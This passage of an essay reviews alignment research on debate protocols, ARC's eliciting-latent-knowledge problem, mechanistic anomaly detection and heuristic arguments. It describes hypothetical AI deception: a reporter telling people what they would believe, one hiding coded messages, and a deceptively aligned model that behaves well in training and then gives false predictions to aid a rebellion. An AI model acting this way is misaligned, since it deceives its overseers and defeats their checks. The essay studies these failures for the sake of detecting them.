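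Suppose Alice defends a false claim with nine subclaims that must all be true, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Under the old rules Bob was stuck. Now he gives each subclaim a probability of 8/9 and adds that exactly one of them is false, so his estimates imply that the whole claim is false. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and bets that Bob has rated it too low, she gains 1/9 when it is true and loses 8/9 when it is false. Her average gain is

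(8/9 × 1/9) − (1/9 × 8/9) = 0.

The general proof starts with a Bob who thinks all combinations of answers are equally likely. Whenever Alice can tell his estimates from the truth, the proof shifts them slightly to reduce the difference she detects. After a limited number of corrections, she can no longer tell them apart, so she cannot profit on average from betting against him.

Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction uses the true answers. It shows that a good enough Bob exists and is not too large, but training would still have to find him. The bound on his size also contains a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 134 million for nine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' description of his effort as comparable to Alice's is therefore true only if she splits claims into very few parts.

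The main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the number of rounds and let ρ measure how fragile Alice's argument is, as defined below.

- Completeness: if Alice can correctly answer every subclaim she raises and her argument is ρ-stable, honesty earns her at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: against any strategy of Alice's there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average payoff to at most *c*/ρᵈ⁺¹ plus a small error, where *c* is the share of questions she answers correctly.

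Alice therefore earns more by answering more questions correctly. Suppose 1 per cent of questions have subclaims she cannot answer and another 1 per cent have no stable argument. If Bob has fully adapted to her strategy and she cannot do noticeably better by changing it, the proof implies that she answers fewer than 5 per cent of questions wrongly. This bound holds only on average, so the judge may still get any particular debate wrong.

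It also assumes that Bob knows what Alice knows. When a reader asked what happens if Alice can see the flaw and Bob can't, Irving replied that the theory covers debaters with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one model. A stronger Alice could find arguments that Bob cannot defend against. Irving also agreed with another reader that consistent biases in human judgement could break the scheme.

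### Stable and fragile arguments

An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims cause an error of at most ρε in the resulting probability for the main claim.

Suppose instead that all nine subclaims are true and Alice knows it. If the conclusion needs all nine, Bob can still reject it by insisting that exactly one is false and giving each an 8/9 probability of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but wrong by only 1/9 about each subclaim, so ρ is 9. If any six subclaims are enough, Bob must hold that at least four are false to reject the conclusion. His probabilities are then wrong by at least 4/9 on average, so Alice can find one that is wrong by at least that much, and ρ is 9/4.

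| | All nine must be true | Any six are enough |
|---|---|---|
| False subclaims needed to overturn the conclusion | 1 | 4 |
| Error Bob must make on some subclaim to reject a true conclusion | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| ρ | 9 | 9/4 |
| ρ⁵, for five rounds | 59,049 | about 58 |

The last row shows roughly how many debates training needs before honesty has a measurable advantage, ignoring constant factors. In the old kind of debate, if Bob attacked subclaims at random, he would also need about 9⁵ debates to catch a single hidden flaw. When every part of an argument must hold, the new rules are therefore no better than guessing.

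A dishonest Alice does not benefit from this, because soundness does not depend on stability. But an honest Alice whose only argument is fragile gets almost no reward, even though she knows the answer and can defend every step.

The definition has already changed once. The first version of the paper limited errors in conditional probabilities, meaning Bob's probability for one subclaim given the answers to earlier ones, and its main theorem contained a mistake as a result. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who then joined as authors, found and repaired the mistake, and the July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. In the nine-part argument, if Bob is certain that exactly one subclaim is false, his overall probability for the ninth is 8/9, but his probability for it given that the first eight are true is zero.

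Stability usually comes from redundancy. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the post that introduced the paper, explain that any claim with enough independent pieces of evidence has a stable argument, which works like a majority vote. They also ask whether a human judge could tell that three pieces of evidence are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines this question, though its author says that no specialist has checked the reasoning. The revised definition allows for the worst possible correlation among Bob's errors, but it can't make up for a lack of independent evidence. For example, nine newspaper reports copied from one press release are only one piece of evidence.

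Even a method without a second debater needs a similar condition. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. They instead let a single model prove its answer to the judge, provided that the answer would stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it changed. The judge can then rely on spot checks, because the proof of a wrong answer would have to contain many errors. Without some such condition, the method cannot work in general, because the judge would have to check every judgement whenever the answer depends on all of them.

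Chen and colleagues think it natural to assume this robustness, because people make mistakes and nobody should trust a conclusion that one mistake could reverse. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless readers, but it does not make a fragile argument robust. Their opening example is a legal contract in which every passage must be right. If five people read each clause of a thousand-clause contract, changing three of the five thousand answers can still reverse the verdict, provided all three concern the same clause. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* also uses the example of contracts, and mentions misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions.

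Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the important problems fall into two groups. Debaters could settle the precise ones, such as mathematical theorems, with computer-checked proofs in the language Lean. They could use the new protocol for conclusions that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. Many arguments would fit well into one group or the other, but the physics arguments of 2019 fit neither very well, since they were informal chains of reasoning in which one bad step could ruin the conclusion. Some claims about software also fit neither group well. A large set of tests is good evidence that a program usually works, but much weaker evidence that nobody has hidden a malicious line in it.

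### Does obfuscation now threaten only completeness?

Soon after the 2025 post appeared, Barnes commented that she was impressed by the technical work but thought it should not substantially change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the paper's title a little misleading. Irving replied that he agreed. The post had already said that the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

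Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on related questions but is not an author of the paper, challenged Barnes. He suggested that obfuscated arguments should now be a problem only for completeness, and that most people who knew about the problem would find this a significant update. He also wondered whether Barnes was objecting that the theorem's small Bob was too weak a result to matter in practice.

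Barnes replied that she had always considered obfuscated arguments a completeness problem. The 2020 post was about how to distinguish a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones, which was consistent with a judge being safe if it ignored every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes also said she did not think the new protocol solved the post's examples.

Barnes is more convincing, at least about the 2020 problem, because the judge still cannot tell whether a fragile argument is honest or obfuscated. Pfau's point is stronger if it is about what researchers could prove. Under the new scoring rules, the judge no longer has to decide which arguments are suspicious enough to ignore. The rules also give honest debaters a reason to look for redundant arguments, and nobody had previously shown how to create that incentive.

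Barnes also wrote that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that depends on every step. That was a fair reading of the first version, which required ρ to be below 1. The 2026 version allows such arguments, but only under conditions that make them nearly useless for training, as the nine-part example shows.

She saw two grounds for hope. A protocol might be able to recognise when the debaters would easily find a flaw if there were one, and obfuscation might rarely come up in practice. On the second point, she thought it plausible that her 2020 recipe for building obfuscated arguments would fail under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know. She also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

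### What experiments could show

The three wanted somewhat different experiments. Barnes favoured well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each question, and a high standard for success, under which judges must get the right answer very reliably rather than just beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Testing for a significant margin takes many questions, so each debate has to be cheap and shallow. Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute, wanted more debates between people, as well as datasets that deliberately probe for obfuscation. He thought experiments since the original paper had been too underpowered to detect the problem. The institute was offering academics and non-profits grants of up to £200,000.

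Pfau proposed a test of how often stable arguments can be found. The debaters see a proof from a textbook. The judge does not see it, but must decide whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater can describe a different, correct proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau admitted that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this case, which makes the test hard for the theory. It is also a good test, because advice about research often depends on similar judgments of taste.

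Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the new game. Both debaters started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters, and debated questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often thousands of words long. Larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. Training ran for up to a hundred rounds, with three debates per question in each. They trained the estimator every round to match the judge's verdicts, and the prover every fifth round to earn more reward.

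Guan and Hou report that the attempt failed because the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. They conclude that incentives which favour honesty in theory need not produce it when models learn by gradual adjustment, and that scale alone does not explain the failure.

The first conclusion fits the theory well enough, because the theorem does not guarantee that training will find a good Bob. The second is hard to support with models this small, because a model that cannot reliably follow the rules is a poor guide to what a capable one would do. When Guan and Hou ran the untrained models on 300 questions as a comparison, some apparently perfect scores came from cases where the estimator had not given a valid probability.

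The experiment also provides little evidence about obfuscation itself. The estimator learned from the true answer to each subclaim, which the judge model supplied, whereas an obfuscated argument consists of subclaims that nobody can readily answer. The experiment did not directly test the stability assumption either. Guan and Hou took a majority vote over repeated checks of the final claims, which makes each verdict more reliable but does not show whether the conclusion depends on a single subclaim. A direct test would have honest debaters argue for answers they know, and measure how much the conclusion changes when the probabilities of the subclaims change. The July 2026 revision still left open the question of when stability can be achieved in practice.

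### What the delay implies about the decision of 2020

The first version of prover-estimator debate came four and a half years after the obfuscated-arguments post. Barnes and Christiano had named two ways forward in 2020, and the later protocol follows the one they did not take, looking for a restricted class of arguments that debate can handle. The obstacle therefore left open a productive line of research and did not prove that debate could not work.

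But the result does not show that they should have stayed. The solution covers only part of the original problem, and it took specialists in complexity theory to find it. It relies on a notion of indistinguishability that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues presented at a conference in 2021, after the two had decided to leave, and the first published theorem needed repair. Two people who had just spent eighteen months on human experiments could reasonably doubt that they would find a solution soon. Their departure also did not end the work, because Irving continued it at two other institutions.

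They never tested how often honest debaters can find arguments that survive a few mistakes, and that omission is harder to defend. The test required people, physics problems and some time, but no new mathematics, and it would have taken far less work than a new protocol. The result would have mattered to both directions they were considering. If such redundant arguments had turned out to be common, the case for leaving debate would have been much weaker. Barnes's later doubts about her debaters' tactics suggest that this was a real possibility.

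One reason for turning away from debate still fully applies. Barnes pointed out in 2025 that even a protocol able to handle large, fragile arguments would miss whatever a model knows but cannot support with any argument that people understand. Christiano's new organisation made eliciting that knowledge the centre of its work.

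## Eliciting latent knowledge and the turn to explanations

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) assume for the sake of argument that debate, amplification and learning the prior all work. They think a serious gap would remain. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts a neural network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. It may find things that human-style reasoning could find only with far more computation. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. The network that only predicts would then contain information that no debate could bring out with a feasible amount of computation.

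### Two reporters with the same training score

Their main example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's locks, alarms and other machinery in ways too complicated for the owner to follow. Its central component is a predictor, a network that takes the current camera footage and a possible series of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. The system searches through many series of actions and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

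Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage is the same either way, but the predictor must somehow represent the thief and the picture to predict it correctly in the second case. Information like this, which affects the predictor's output without appearing in it, is called latent knowledge.

To get at this information, Christiano and his co-authors add a reporter, a second part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. The owner wants a direct translator, which translates what the predictor represents as true into human terms. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which answers with what a person would believe after watching the footage.

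| What happens | Predicted footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond in place | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect picture | Diamond in place | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

People can label the first two cases reliably, so they use those for training. Training scores a reporter *r* by its total loss, Σ ℓ(*r*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ), where *y*ᵢ is the human label for case *x*ᵢ and ℓ measures how far the answer is from the label. The two reporters give the same answers to the training questions, so they get the same score.

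Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and a convincing fake fools them in twenty. The direct translator's answers differ from those twenty labels, while the human simulator's answers match all 10,000, so training now favours the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether gradient descent would produce a human simulator or a model that answers honestly. They consider it plausible that a model that learns to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly, but they argue that the training score does not guarantee this.

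### Looking for the worst case

ARC searched for a better method by playing a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible predictor for which the strategy would produce a bad reporter. If the builder can't show that this case is incoherent or that the strategy would handle it, the builder drops the strategy and proposes another.

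The breaker's case can be unlikely, as long as it is possible. But it must be a case where the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer to a straightforward question while the predictor clearly represents the right one. This requirement avoids arguments about what knowledge is.

One strategy is to have a trusted human operator run the vault, try to fool human observers watching the footage, and then label each case with what really happened. A reporter that imitates the observers will get some labels wrong. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong.

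The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an extremely thorough observer, who checks for all hundred. This reporter answers every training question correctly. But the AI system may later corrupt the camera's memory using a property of transistors unknown to humans. The thorough observer would miss this, so the reporter would answer that the diamond is there.

Another strategy penalises reporters for using the later stages of the predictor's computation, without changing the labels. A predictor that follows events in order computes that a thief has taken the diamond before it computes what the camera will show for the rest of the day. The direct translator can answer from the earlier stage, but the human simulator needs the complete footage, so its penalty should be larger.

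This fails if a thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the predictor has not yet computed whether the theft happens. A reporter can therefore keep its penalty low by stopping once it can determine either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. Here it stops early and gives the wrong answer.

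Two people with a whiteboard can use this method to reject a strategy in an afternoon, when testing it on a real network might take months. But the method also rules out any strategy that fails for one imaginary predictor, even though that strategy may work for every network anyone actually builds. Christiano and colleagues accept this because they want a strategy that will keep working however capable models become. If they had to protect people from a powerful system at short notice, they would still use several of the strategies they had rejected. They would train many different reporters and treat an action as suspect if any one of them reported tampering.

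Christiano estimated perhaps a 50 per cent chance that the worst-case problem has a solution, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year.

### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that survived the counterexamples ARC had already listed. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals and awards totalling $70,000 to eight people. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that the contest drew 197 proposals in all, and that ARC spent $274,000 on 32 prizes of at most $20,000 each and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

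About half the winning entries shared the basic idea of rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI model with some task. True answers about the vault ought to be more useful than guesses about what a person would believe. The breaker replied that the reporter could hide a code in its answers. People watching the footage cannot tell what is happening outside the camera's view, so the reporter can make up those details and use them to pass information to the other model.

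One entrant made a rarer proposal, to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state barely changes. In a series of thefts, for example, the thief might put up a fake picture faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of video. The human simulator's answer then flips from "gone" to "there", although almost nothing has changed in the room. But a predictor might store its model of the world as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" to one of them would barely alter the list but greatly change the world it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

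ARC found some new tricks and counterexamples among the entries, but most explored approaches it had already considered. It admitted it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. This is some evidence that the simple ideas were running out, but it is weakened by the fact that the entrants all had the same long report to start from, which included a list of promising directions. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a forum post encouraging people to enter, explains that the contest existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire.

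The entries do not seem to have changed ARC's direction. An appendix to the 2021 report had already described the approach ARC took up next as the one its researchers were probably most excited about.

### From consistent answers to the reasons for them

That approach grew out of checks on whether a reporter's answers are consistent across many cases. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, some actions involve repeatedly reading one part of the computer's memory, and the predictor represents the fact that this often corrupts the camera. For these actions it gives a 49 per cent chance of tampering and a 1 per cent chance that the vault really stops a thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time.

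A person does not know that the memory trick matters, and considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations of the footage. The human simulator therefore reports each of them in about 25 per cent of cases. But it reports both in only about 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with about 6 per cent if the two were independent, because either one is enough to explain what the camera shows. The direct translator's answers do not have this pattern, so penalising it in training would favour honesty.

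A bad reporter could learn to hide the pattern, however, and to evade each new check. So the appendix suggests asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's internal picture is, whereas the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that matches the footage. The appendix acknowledges that this idea is vague and that it has no good answer to what a "reason" is.

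In November 2022, Christiano turned the idea into a plan in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Xu. The plan no longer needs a reporter. Researchers collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there, and find an explanation, π, of how the predictor's weights produce the images in those cases. The explanation might be that the network represents light bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. When the predictor later shows a safe diamond for a new plan of action, the researchers check whether π accounts for that image too. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a replica between two frames, π doesn't account for the image, which stays the same because the thief copied the diamond carefully.

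This is mechanistic anomaly detection. It looks for unusual processing inside the network, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Processing can be unusual even when the input looks normal.

### Four premises

The plan depends on four premises:

- The predictor's behaviour has an explanation in terms of its weights and inputs.
- Researchers can say precisely what counts as an explanation.
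- They can find explanations for the behaviours that matter.
- These explanations apply to honest cases and not to tampered ones.

A network's behaviour probably has an explanation. When a network produces footage of a diamond, millions of pixels agree from several angles and stay consistent over time, which does not happen by accident. One explanation is that its developers trained it to match reality, but after training its outputs depend only on its weights and inputs, so an explanation in those terms should also be possible. That explanation may be no simpler than the network itself. The 2021 report describes a degenerate kind of reason, "just because", which amounts to running the whole computation on many inputs and seeing that the pattern holds, and this would not help in judging a new case.

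ARC did not yet have a precise definition of an explanation. Requiring a mathematical proof would be unrealistic, since nobody expects to prove that a large network's weights make predicted objects stay where they are. ARC was therefore trying to define heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs and can be revised. Christiano thought that causal scrubbing, a technique from Redwood Research, might serve instead.

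Finding explanations was the doubtful part of the plan. Christiano wrote that "there's a good chance that it won't be possible", by this plan or any other. Yet ARC was spending about a third of its research on defining explanations and another third on how to use them. Christiano's reason was that it is hard to design a search before knowing exactly what to search for. ARC could make some progress on finding explanations by studying cases where the right one was obvious but seemed hard to compute, though it could not properly test this part of the plan in isolation.

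He also gave two reasons to think that failure at this stage would not be a complete loss. First, in the cases where ARC's search methods failed, gradient descent seemed unable to learn an honest reporter even from correct labels, so every other approach to ELK might fail there too. Second, if the search was the only problem left, ARC would have turned a vague problem about knowledge into a well-defined problem about algorithms. The second reason is stronger, because the first matters only for comparing approaches to ELK and doesn't help a developer who needs a safe system.

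### Telling good reasons from bad ones

A real network probably has many reasons for predicting that the diamond will look safe, and nobody will have labelled them good or bad. Christiano's method requires only a number, ε, larger than the share of training cases with a bad reason. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training behaviour might be the complete set of good ones. The method flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it.

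Suppose that in training the diamond looks safe 95 per cent of the time because nobody touched it, 4.9 per cent because a guard moved it and put it back, and 0.1 per cent because of tampering that nobody noticed. If ε is 1 per cent, a set of reasons could be the complete set of good ones only if it accounts for at least 99 per cent of the training cases. "Untouched" and "guard" together account for 99.9 per cent but do not explain a new case of tampering, so the method flags it. A new case involving the guard passes, because any set that leaves out the guard accounts for at most 95.1 per cent, which is below the threshold.

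If the guard had been responsible for only 0.5 per cent of cases, "untouched" alone could have accounted for more than 99 per cent, and the method would have flagged the guard as well. Christiano regards these false alarms as manageable. He is more worried about good reasons that never occur in training. If nobody tries to rob the vault during training, a clever new defence against robbers is as unfamiliar as a hacked camera.

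In a comment on the Alignment Forum version of the post, Vaniver thought this was the typical case, because people want advanced AI to do new things, such as cure a cancer that nobody has cured before, and there are no past cures to provide a normal reason. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but need not stay healthy for the normal reason. The treatment can be new as long as the patient's health leads to the camera images in the usual way.

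To separate the two, he suggested using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, the diamond is still in place and affects both the camera and the plate, whereas a thief who fakes both readings gives them a different common cause. The modified method is to require an explanation to account for each reading separately in the new case, and then check whether it must also account for their agreement. If the defence is real, it must, because the explanation has to include the fact that the diamond is safe, which normally makes the readings agree. An explanation that can leave the agreement unexplained is a sign of tampering. ARC mostly set the idea aside because whether it works depends on details of explanations that ARC did not yet have.

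Ramana Kumar, who had shared one of the contest prizes, doubted that π would track the right thing even without new defences. The explanation describes circuits in a network, and those circuits might behave as if objects stay put in every training case without representing that fact, then break down on a new input. The diamond would be gone, but π would still explain the picture. Christiano answered that an explanation can cover both the old cases and the new one without causing a problem, as long as another covers only the old ones, because the method considers all explanations. He asked what could be happening in the world to make the diamond look undisturbed in such a case, and he tentatively thought that no such case exists.

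That reply shifts the burden of proof to Kumar, who had to find a concrete failure in a method whose central term was undefined. In ARC's game, the builder could also ask for more detail, but the breaker had a definite strategy to attack.

Another question is whether two mechanisms that differ in principle can always be told apart in a reasonable amount of computing time. Christiano's example was an old test for prime numbers. If *n* is prime, then *x*ⁿ and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*, for every whole number *x*. A few composite numbers also pass, starting with 561 (3 × 11 × 17). They pass for a different reason, and a small change to the test distinguishes them from primes. For instance, if *n* is prime, *x*² leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n* only if *x* leaves remainder 1 or *n* − 1. But 67² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, so 561 is not prime.

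Christiano knew of no clear case in which two mechanisms were distinct but no efficient method could tell them apart, and he asked for an example. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* addresses this question separately. The prime-number case is encouraging, but mathematicians have studied primes for centuries, and nobody has studied the inside of a particular neural network for that long.

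### What ARC gave up and what it gained

The original problem was to get a model to answer any straightforward question about what it represents as true. The new one is to decide whether a particular output has its usual cause. A detector can show that something is wrong with the picture of the diamond, but not whether a thief has taken the diamond or where it is now. It also needs a set of cases that people are confident are almost all genuine, and a behaviour regular enough to have a usual cause.

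The new plan is less of a retreat than it looks, because the 2021 report had already argued that a narrow form of ELK might be enough for safety. The report's example was an AI system told to put a strawberry on a plate. People may never agree on which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, but they can ask whether this one came from a strawberry plant in the ordinary way. Christiano noted in a comment that the new plan was close to this discussion. ARC had first tried simple methods that avoided hard philosophical questions, but had now given up on those methods.

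The structure of the research plan also changed. The strategies of 2021 were alternatives, and any one of them would have been enough if it had survived. The 2022 plan depended on four premises that all had to hold, which Christiano acknowledged when he listed the steps that could fail. The reason for accepting this was that every simple strategy had a weakness in the worst case. Nobody knew how to get round these weaknesses, but the search had been limited to a small group and a two-month contest, and it did not prove that no simple strategy exists. In 2021, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" itself described some of the counterexamples, especially those to the consistency checks, as far from conclusive.

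The plan might also help with a second danger, deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because that serves some other goal, and stops when it sees an opportunity. Christiano imagines a model that wants to produce paperclips. It predicts videos accurately during training because it needs to survive, and after release it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. In training, its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. After release, its answers vary because its strategy changes. A detector might notice the difference, and the developers could then shut the model down and retrain it on that case. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Xu, likewise presents the research as a possible alarm for "treacherous turns".

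Whether the alarm would sound depends on how finely an explanation divides up the model's reasoning. In a coarse explanation, both behaviours have the same cause, since the model always does whatever leads to more paperclips. Vikrant Varma, who had shared the prize with Kumar, suggested that a model might already be reasoning deceptively throughout training, perhaps because it had read about anomaly detection. Deception would then be part of the normal reason for its behaviour. Christiano thought the method could cope with this, but it would have to distinguish "plans ahead and decides to be honest" from "plans ahead and decides to lie". In his post he hopes this is possible but doesn't argue that it is.

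Another reader worried that retraining would teach models to avoid the alarm. Christiano proposed using each alarm to trigger a slow, trusted form of human review, and training on its verdict. This works only if the review gets the right answer. He also conceded in the post that even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic in some situations.

Another benefit was that other researchers could start experiments at once, because existing models posed hard problems of anomaly detection even though they did not pose hard versions of ELK. One such problem is recognising when a network's output comes from a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted in training. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* later reported detectors that worked well on some similar tasks.

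ARC's theorists could no longer look for counterexamples straight away, however, which had made their earlier work fast. Kumar complained that the new approach was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" the diamond is gone while the usual explanation still applies, and the proposal seemed to rule this out by definition. Christiano replied that the plan rested on a real claim, that if every small argument explaining the training behaviour also fits a new case, then the model does not know that anything is wrong. He compared Kumar's objection to judging the third step of a plan before seeing how the first turned out. That is a fair defence of the plan's logic, but it meant the breaker had to wait until ARC could define an explanation.

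## Heuristic arguments and the difficulty of finding explanations

Mathematicians often believe a statement long before anyone can prove it, and they can usually give reasons. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether a computer could weigh such reasons by fixed rules, as it can already check proofs. If it could, ARC would have the definition of "explanation" that its plan for anomaly detection needed.

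The reasons take the form of heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument proceeds by deduction, like a proof, but fills the gaps with default guesses. It yields an estimate, which people revise when someone points out structure that the argument missed. The main default is the presumption of independence. If nobody knows of a connection between two quantities *X* and *Y*, the argument estimates the average of their product by multiplying their averages:

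E[*XY*] ≈ E[*X*] × E[*Y*].

For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* are three fair coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The statement "*x* and *y*" is true when both are 1, which has probability 1/4, and "*y* and *z*" has the same probability. Someone who sees no connection between the two statements estimates the chance that both are true as 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Learning that *y* appears in both raises the estimate to 1/8, because both statements are true exactly when all three tosses are heads. The difference of 1/16 is the covariance of the two statements, which measures how much two quantities tend to be high together.

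The same reasoning supports the twin prime conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. Near a large number *N*, about one number in ln *N* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are independent, there are about *N*/(ln *N*)² such pairs up to *N*, and this estimate grows without limit as *N* increases. Known corrections raise it by about 30 per cent, mainly because *x* + 2 is odd whenever *x* is.

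However, the argument predicts just as many prime pairs of the form *x* and *x* + 1, when the only such pair is 2 and 3. One of any two neighbouring numbers is even, and noticing this overturns the estimate. The argument also predicts roughly one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, where there are four, but nobody would rethink it for that reason, because the error is ordinary bad luck.

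Christiano and his co-authors thought they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 per cent of the unsolved number theory problems listed on Wikipedia. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, because they had no formal standard for judging their own arguments.

### What an estimator should do

A proof checker can accept a proof, accept a disproof or give no verdict. Christiano and colleagues wanted a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity *X* and any set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ and always returns a best guess, Ẽ(*X*, π₁, …, πₙ). They listed six properties it should have. Its guess for a constant should be that constant, and its guess for a sum should be the sum of its guesses for the terms. Its guesses should be consistent with whatever the arguments prove. Irrelevant arguments should not change its guess, and neither should repeating or reordering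 the arguments. It should presume that two quantities are independent unless an argument connects them.

They knew of no estimator with all six. One simple candidate estimates a quantity as the midpoint of the range people have proved for it. Suppose *A* and *B* are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The candidate then gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of 1/2. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination is correct.

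Even an ideal estimator will sometimes become less accurate as it sees more arguments. If *A*, *B* and *C* are each either +1 or −1, a sensible first guess for their sum is 0. A proof that *A* is +1 raises the guess to 1. But if *B* and *C* both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, and a valid argument has moved the guess the wrong way. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can mislead the estimator like this on purpose. This is a serious problem for a safety method, because the search for arguments must not favour reassuring ones.

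ARC was still looking for a satisfactory estimator two years later, when it published *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024).

### Carrying an estimate through a network

For neural networks, ARC had a cruder method to work with in the meantime. A network computes in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, then applies a simple function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Covariance propagation follows the average of each number and the covariance of each pair through these steps:

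1. Start with the averages, μ, and covariances, Σ, of the inputs.
2. For the weighted sums, calculate the new averages, *W*μ + *b*, and the new covariances, *W*Σ*W*ᵀ, where *W* holds the layer's weights and *b* its constants. This step is exact.
3. Treat the sums as if they followed a bell curve, and work out their averages and covariances after ReLU.
4. Repeat for the next layer until the output.

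Suppose three independent inputs, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, follow bell curves around zero, each with variance 1. (Variance measures how spread out a quantity is.) The first layer computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₂ + *x*₃. Each sum has variance 2, and their covariance is 1 because they share *x*₂, much as the two statements about coins shared *y*. After ReLU, each variance is about 0.68 and the covariance is about 0.29. If the network then adds the two results, the variance of its output is

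0.68 + 0.68 + (2 × 0.29) = 1.94.

An estimate that ignored the shared input would give only 1.36.

The calculation uses no sampling, and in this small case the answer is exact apart from rounding. In a deeper network the answer is only approximate, because numbers that have passed through a ReLU no longer follow a bell curve.

Covariances also miss connections that involve three or more quantities. Suppose two fair coins each count as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and a third quantity is 1 if exactly one coin lands heads and 0 otherwise. Any two of the three quantities are independent, so every covariance is zero and the default estimate of the probability that all three equal 1 is 1/8, when the true probability is 0. An estimator can correct this by tracking higher cumulants, which describe how larger groups of quantities vary together. But a layer of 1,000 units has about 500,000 pairs and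 166 million triples, so the estimator must be given advice about which ones matter.

Christiano and colleagues built an estimator for logical circuits that takes this kind of advice. It often returned impossible answers, such as probabilities above 1. The researchers thought combining partial information coherently was the largest difficulty in moving from formal proofs to formal heuristic arguments.

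### Three tasks that could not all come first

In late 2022, ARC divided its plan into three tasks: formalising heuristic arguments as a definition of "explanation", finding explanations for the behaviours that matter, and using those explanations to detect anomalies.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies the search for explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk. ARC had some intuition about why the other two tasks should be possible, and expected significant progress on them within six months. It had no simple account of why the search should be possible, and Christiano thought it might well not be. Yet ARC planned to spend only about 30 per cent of its effort on the search.

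Christiano had defended this order by arguing that a search is hard to design before anyone has defined its target. The rule of dividing the time a test takes by its chance of failure works only if a team can test the parts in any order, which was not possible here. The search might take two years or twenty to fail, but the team could not clearly establish that it had failed without at least a provisional definition of the target.

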